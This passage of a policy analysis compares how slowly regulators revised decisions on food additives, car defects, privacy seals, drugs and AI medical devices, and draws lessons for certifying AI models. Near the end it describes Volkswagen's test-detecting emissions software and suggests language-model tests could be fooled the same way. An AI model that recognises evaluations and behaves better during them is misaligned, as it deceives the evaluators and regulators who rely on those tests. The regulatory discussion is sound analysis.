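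When the agency reviewed the evidence in 2014, it found no sign of a health threat at the permitted level, but many of the studies were too poor to establish a safe level for long-term use. Government researchers then tested the oil on rats, at doses closer to what people drink, and published the results in 2022. The oil damaged the animals' thyroids, and bromine built up in their bodies. The FDA estimated that brominated fats could remain there for up to 587 days after the animals stopped eating the oil. On 3 November 2023, it proposed ending the authorisation. It did so on 3 July 2024 and gave producers until 2 August 2025 to comply.

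If the 2022 experiments were the first credible evidence against the lower dose of brominated vegetable oil, the FDA took less than two years to recognize the problem and another eight months to decide. Counting from the concerns raised in 1970, revision took 54 years. The shorter count is a fairer measure of how the FDA responded to proof of harm. But the agency said in 1970 that the 15 ppm limit needed long-term studies, then let sales continue for half a century without adequate ones, even though substitutes were available and the European Union and Japan did not permit the oil in drinks. An AI developer could create the same problem by releasing a model provisionally, pending further tests, without setting an expiry date for that decision.

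### Tara flour

In 2022 the food delivery company Daily Harvest sold a frozen lentil dish containing tara flour, a new ingredient made from the seeds of a South American plant. The FDA received about 400 reports of illness. The company recalled the dish that June and, in its own investigation, identified the flour as a possible cause.

Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026) reports that the FDA asked for records showing that the company had concluded the flour was GRAS and received none. There may therefore have been no safety determination. The blog's author represents hundreds of the people who fell ill, and so has an interest in blaming the ingredient. The flour went from a mill in Peru to an importer in Colorado and then to a manufacturer in Minnesota. US law already required importers to verify their foreign suppliers, but the flour still reached customers. Developers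 who build AI products from other companies' models and datasets face a similar risk that each company relies on the one before it.

Canada told businesses to stop buying and selling tara flour on 28 September 2023. The FDA published its decision on 15 May 2024, 692 days after the recall notice of 23 June 2022. FDA (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence of safety for the flour to be GRAS, but it did not establish that the flour was toxic and found no evidence that it had caused the outbreak. The recall had already removed the lentil dish from sale, so the delay mattered mainly for other products that might have used the flour.

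### A duty to notify the FDA

In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make GRAS notices compulsory. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) describes seven exceptions, including one for substances that already have a "no questions" letter. For one year after the rule takes effect, companies could also register substances already on the market without providing safety data.

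The FDA still would not have to agree before a sale. A company could start selling a substance before it sends a notice and continue during the review, which Food Safety Magazine (2026) calculates could take up to 405 days. If a company never sends a notice, the FDA would consider this when choosing which substances to examine next. The rule adds no penalty, though existing law lets the government seize food containing an unapproved additive. Ronholm (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique for Consumer Reports, argues that non-compliance should trigger immediate action.

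Marler Blog supports the rule but argues that it would not have kept Daily Harvest's dish off the market. The dates support this argument, since the dish went on sale in April 2022 and people fell ill in June. Even a notice filed on the first day would have passed little more than the FDA's 45-day preliminary check by then. The rule would do more for the revision of safety determinations, because it would let the FDA withdraw a "no questions" letter, and a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer count as having met its duty.

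The FDA may not have the power to require these notices. In 2016 it stated that it lacked express authority to do so (Beveridge & Diamond, *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, 2026). It now relies on implied authority, arguing that it needs the notices to find substances that legally require approval. Congress expressly created a compulsory notification programme for food packaging substances in 1997 but never did so for GRAS substances, which weakens the agency's argument. Reynolds and colleagues add that courts now defer less to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The FDA's acting head has acknowledged that full premarket approval would need an act of Congress.

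The other dispute is over staffing. NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) quotes an industry representative who expects the workload to grow from tens of notices to potentially thousands, with no new resources. Gibson Dunn notes that the FDA has not estimated how many staff it would need, and Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) warns that a backlog of unreviewed notices could grow. The FDA has received about 48 notices a year since 1998. If the 2,000 unreported substances in its central estimate all needed full notices, reviewing them at that pace would take more than 40 years. The option to register old substances without data avoids this backlog but leaves their safety unexamined.

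The public can comment until 9 December 2026. According to Marler Blog, the duty would bind companies in 2029 at the earliest. That estimate is slightly too pessimistic, because a final rule published in January 2027 would take effect in March and bind companies 18 months later, in September 2028.

### Where the comparison with food fails

An ingredient stays the same for decades, so the Dutch experiment of 1990 applied to margarine from both 1960 and 2010. A test of an AI model, however, may be out of date before an authority responds. If AI regulators took as long as the FDA took over trans fat, they would rule on a model that had been off the market for 20 years. Their decisions would have more effect if they covered a problem that successive versions share, such as a faulty training method or an unsafe dataset.

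Food scientists can also measure a dose. The FDA typically requires an additive to be harmless to animals at 100 times the amount people are likely to eat, to allow for differences between species. AI testers have no equivalent safety margin, because the danger of a model's answers does not rise in proportion to the number of questions it is asked.

In one respect, AI faults may be easier to detect than the harm from trans fat, because a chatbot's dangerous answer leaves a record if someone keeps the log. Heart disease is common and develops over decades, so nobody could attribute one person's heart attack to trans fat.

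### Self-certified cars

A US carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and tests some cars after they go on sale, but it does not approve models in advance. In Europe, a national authority must approve a new type of car before its maker can sell it.

The standards do not cover every danger, so a US carmaker must recall cars with a safety defect even if they meet every standard. It must also tell NHTSA within five working days of finding that the defect exists. AI incident laws set similar deadlines, which also run from the company's own discovery.

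The General Motors ignition switch case shows how long it can take for that deadline to start. From 2002, GM sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. GM engineers opened an inquiry into the stalling in November 2004. The lawyer Anton Valukas, whom GM later hired to investigate, found that staff had treated the fault as an inconvenience to customers because they did not understand that it also disabled the airbags.

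In February 2007, before GM made the connection, a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash linked the company's ignition switch to airbags that had failed to inflate. That year an NHTSA official proposed investigating the airbags, but the agency decided that the data showed no clear trend. GM staff knew of the danger by the spring of 2012, according to the company's later settlement with the Justice Department. GM reported the defect on 7 February 2014, and by the end of March it had extended the recall to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the fault. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum, for reporting the defect late.

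A recall also takes time to reach drivers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners brought in an average of about 65% of recalled vehicles for repair. If uptake lag is measured as the time until 90% of copies have changed, many car recalls never reach that point.

Tesla could update its cars quickly. In October 2015 it introduced Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. A driver using it died in May 2016. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. On 12 September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, concluded that Autopilot's design had let the driver disengage from driving for too long. The board recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

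NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, though the company did not accept the agency's analysis. The recall came six years and three months after the Safety Board's findings. Tesla sent most owners the remedy over the internet, but in April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was good enough, because crashes had continued.

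Autopilot is one of the closer comparisons with AI models, since it is an AI product that its maker can update remotely. No federal standard covered how it should keep drivers attentive, so Tesla could correctly certify its cars without certifying the feature that later caused the recall. The comparison fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because their publishers usually have no list of users to contact, while carmakers can find owners through state registrations. Serious crashes also produce police reports, while a harmful conversation with a chatbot may remain private.

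### Privacy seals

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. The websites paid for the seal, much as AI companies now pay for certificates.

The economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified websites with others in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). He used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for unwanted email, harmful downloads and other problems. In early 2006 it rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified websites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other popular websites in the data. Edelman's explanation is that a dubious website gains more from a seal than a famous shop that customers already trust, so if the certifier checks little, dubious websites are more likely to apply and receive the seal.

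Customers who took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of honesty would have been misled, although nearly 95% of the certified websites passed SiteAdvisor's tests. Those tests did not cover exactly what TRUSTe certified, since a website can send spam and still describe its privacy practices accurately. Websites with a rival seal, BBBOnLine, did slightly better than average, so the problem came from TRUSTe's checks rather than from seals in general.

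The Federal Trade Commission announced a case against TRUSTe on 17 November 2014. TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified companies every year but had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. It agreed to pay $200,000, which was less than $200 per missed check and possibly less than it had saved by skipping them. The Commission acted 22 months after the practice had stopped. In the meantime, anyone who relied on a seal could not tell whether TRUSTe had done its yearly check.

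TRUSTe had thousands of clients, so it depended less on each one than a certifier of frontier AI would. But the few companies that build frontier models are too well known for a certifier to overlook a bad reputation, so Edelman's result probably applies better to the many small companies that sell AI agents and add-ons.

### Drugs and AI medical devices

Regulators review drugs before sale, so drug withdrawals show how long revision takes when the maker does not decide alone that a product is safe. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, collected cases from around the world between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of an adverse reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and in a quarter of cases it was about 15 years or more. The delay did not consistently shorten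 over the decades.

This interval combines the recognition lag and the decision lag. It starts at the first report, which may describe a single patient and prove very little. Still, individual case reports were the main evidence in 72% of the withdrawals, so authorities often acted without a large study. Much of the delay may have come from waiting for enough similar reports, as in the earlier formula for waiting time.

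Regulators also disagreed about the same drugs. Of the 462 products, only 43 left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in only one country. Local diseases or a lack of alternatives could explain some of these differences, but the differences are too large for the scientific evidence alone to explain.

Authorities can combine reports about a drug more easily than reports about an AI model. Doctors also learn to report side effects, while chatbot users rarely know where to report a fault. A clear pattern of reports will therefore probably take longer to emerge for AI models, unless their developers search the logs.

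Medical devices that contain AI are a closer match. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 such devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had more recalls. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are similar to an earlier device, and this route usually does not require a new trial on patients.

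An early recall can mean that the review missed an obvious fault or that someone found a subtle one quickly, and the study's data cannot distinguish the two. Many of the devices were only a few years old, so any late recalls had not happened yet and early ones are overrepresented. Most of the devices do one narrow job, such as marking possible tumours on a scan, and doctors can compare the result with a later diagnosis. General-purpose models have no fixed list of jobs, so a similar review would find fewer of their faults.

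### Dates across the older regimes

| Case | Start of fault | First credible evidence | Acknowledgement | Formal reclassification | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially hydrogenated oils | By 1958, if harm counts rather than expert opinion | 1990 | 17 November 1999 | 17 June 2015 | 18 June 2018 to 1 January 2021 (deadlines) |
| Brominated vegetable oil at 15 ppm | 1970 | 2022; disputed | By 3 November 2023 | 3 July 2024 | 2 August 2025 (deadline) |
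| Tara flour | By April 2022 | June 2022 | 10 April 2024 (FDA memo) | 15 May 2024 | June 2022, for the recalled dish |
| GM ignition switch | 2002 | November 2004 inside GM; February 2007 outside | Spring 2012 inside GM; 7 February 2014 publicly | 7 February 2014 | Gradual, from spring 2014 |
| Tesla Autopilot | October 2015 | 12 September 2017 | By 12 December 2023 | 12 December 2023 | From December 2023; adequacy disputed |
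| TRUSTe's yearly checks | 2006 | Unknown | Unknown | 17 November 2014 | January 2013 |

### Does review before sale shorten the delay?

These records give little reason to think that prior review speeds up revision. Approved drugs took a median of six years from the first report to the first withdrawal, about as long as Autopilot took from the Safety Board's findings to the recall. The comparison is rough, because the drug figure covers hundreds of cases and the other cases are famous failures. But if prior review greatly sped up revision, the drug delays should have been much shorter than the other delays.

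US carmakers certify safety themselves, but they need an exhaust emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they can sell a model. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for diesel cars whose software recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. The fraud began with 2009 models and went undetected for more than five years. University researchers published suspicious road-test results in May 2014, and the agency accused the company 16 months later, in September 2015. This was faster than GM's seven years, though the test results were also easier to interpret than scattered crashes. The agency's review failed to prevent the fraud because it relied on tests that the cars could recognise, a weakness that tests of language models may share.

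Prior review has a clearer record of keeping some harmful products out. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, which was already popular in Germany. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data until the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961 because it caused severe birth defects. Some American patients had received it in trials, but the country avoided most of the harm. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused the application. The review worked partly by delaying the sale until evidence arrived from abroad. A regulator could not learn from another country's experience with an AI model that launches everywhere on the same day.

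Once a product is on sale, the speed of a regulator's revision may depend more on opposition than on who first certified the product. The FDA took eight months to turn its proposal on brominated vegetable oil into a final rule, and the just over 40 comments it received all supported the change. For partially hydrogenated oils, the same step took 19 months and drew more than 6,000 comments, including many objections to the decision or to the agency's science. The FDA had itself authorised brominated vegetable oil, and it had never listed the most common forms of partially hydrogenated oils. But many companies had already stopped using brominated vegetable oil, while replacing partially hydrogenated oils would cost the food industry an estimated $12 billion to $14 billion over 20 years.
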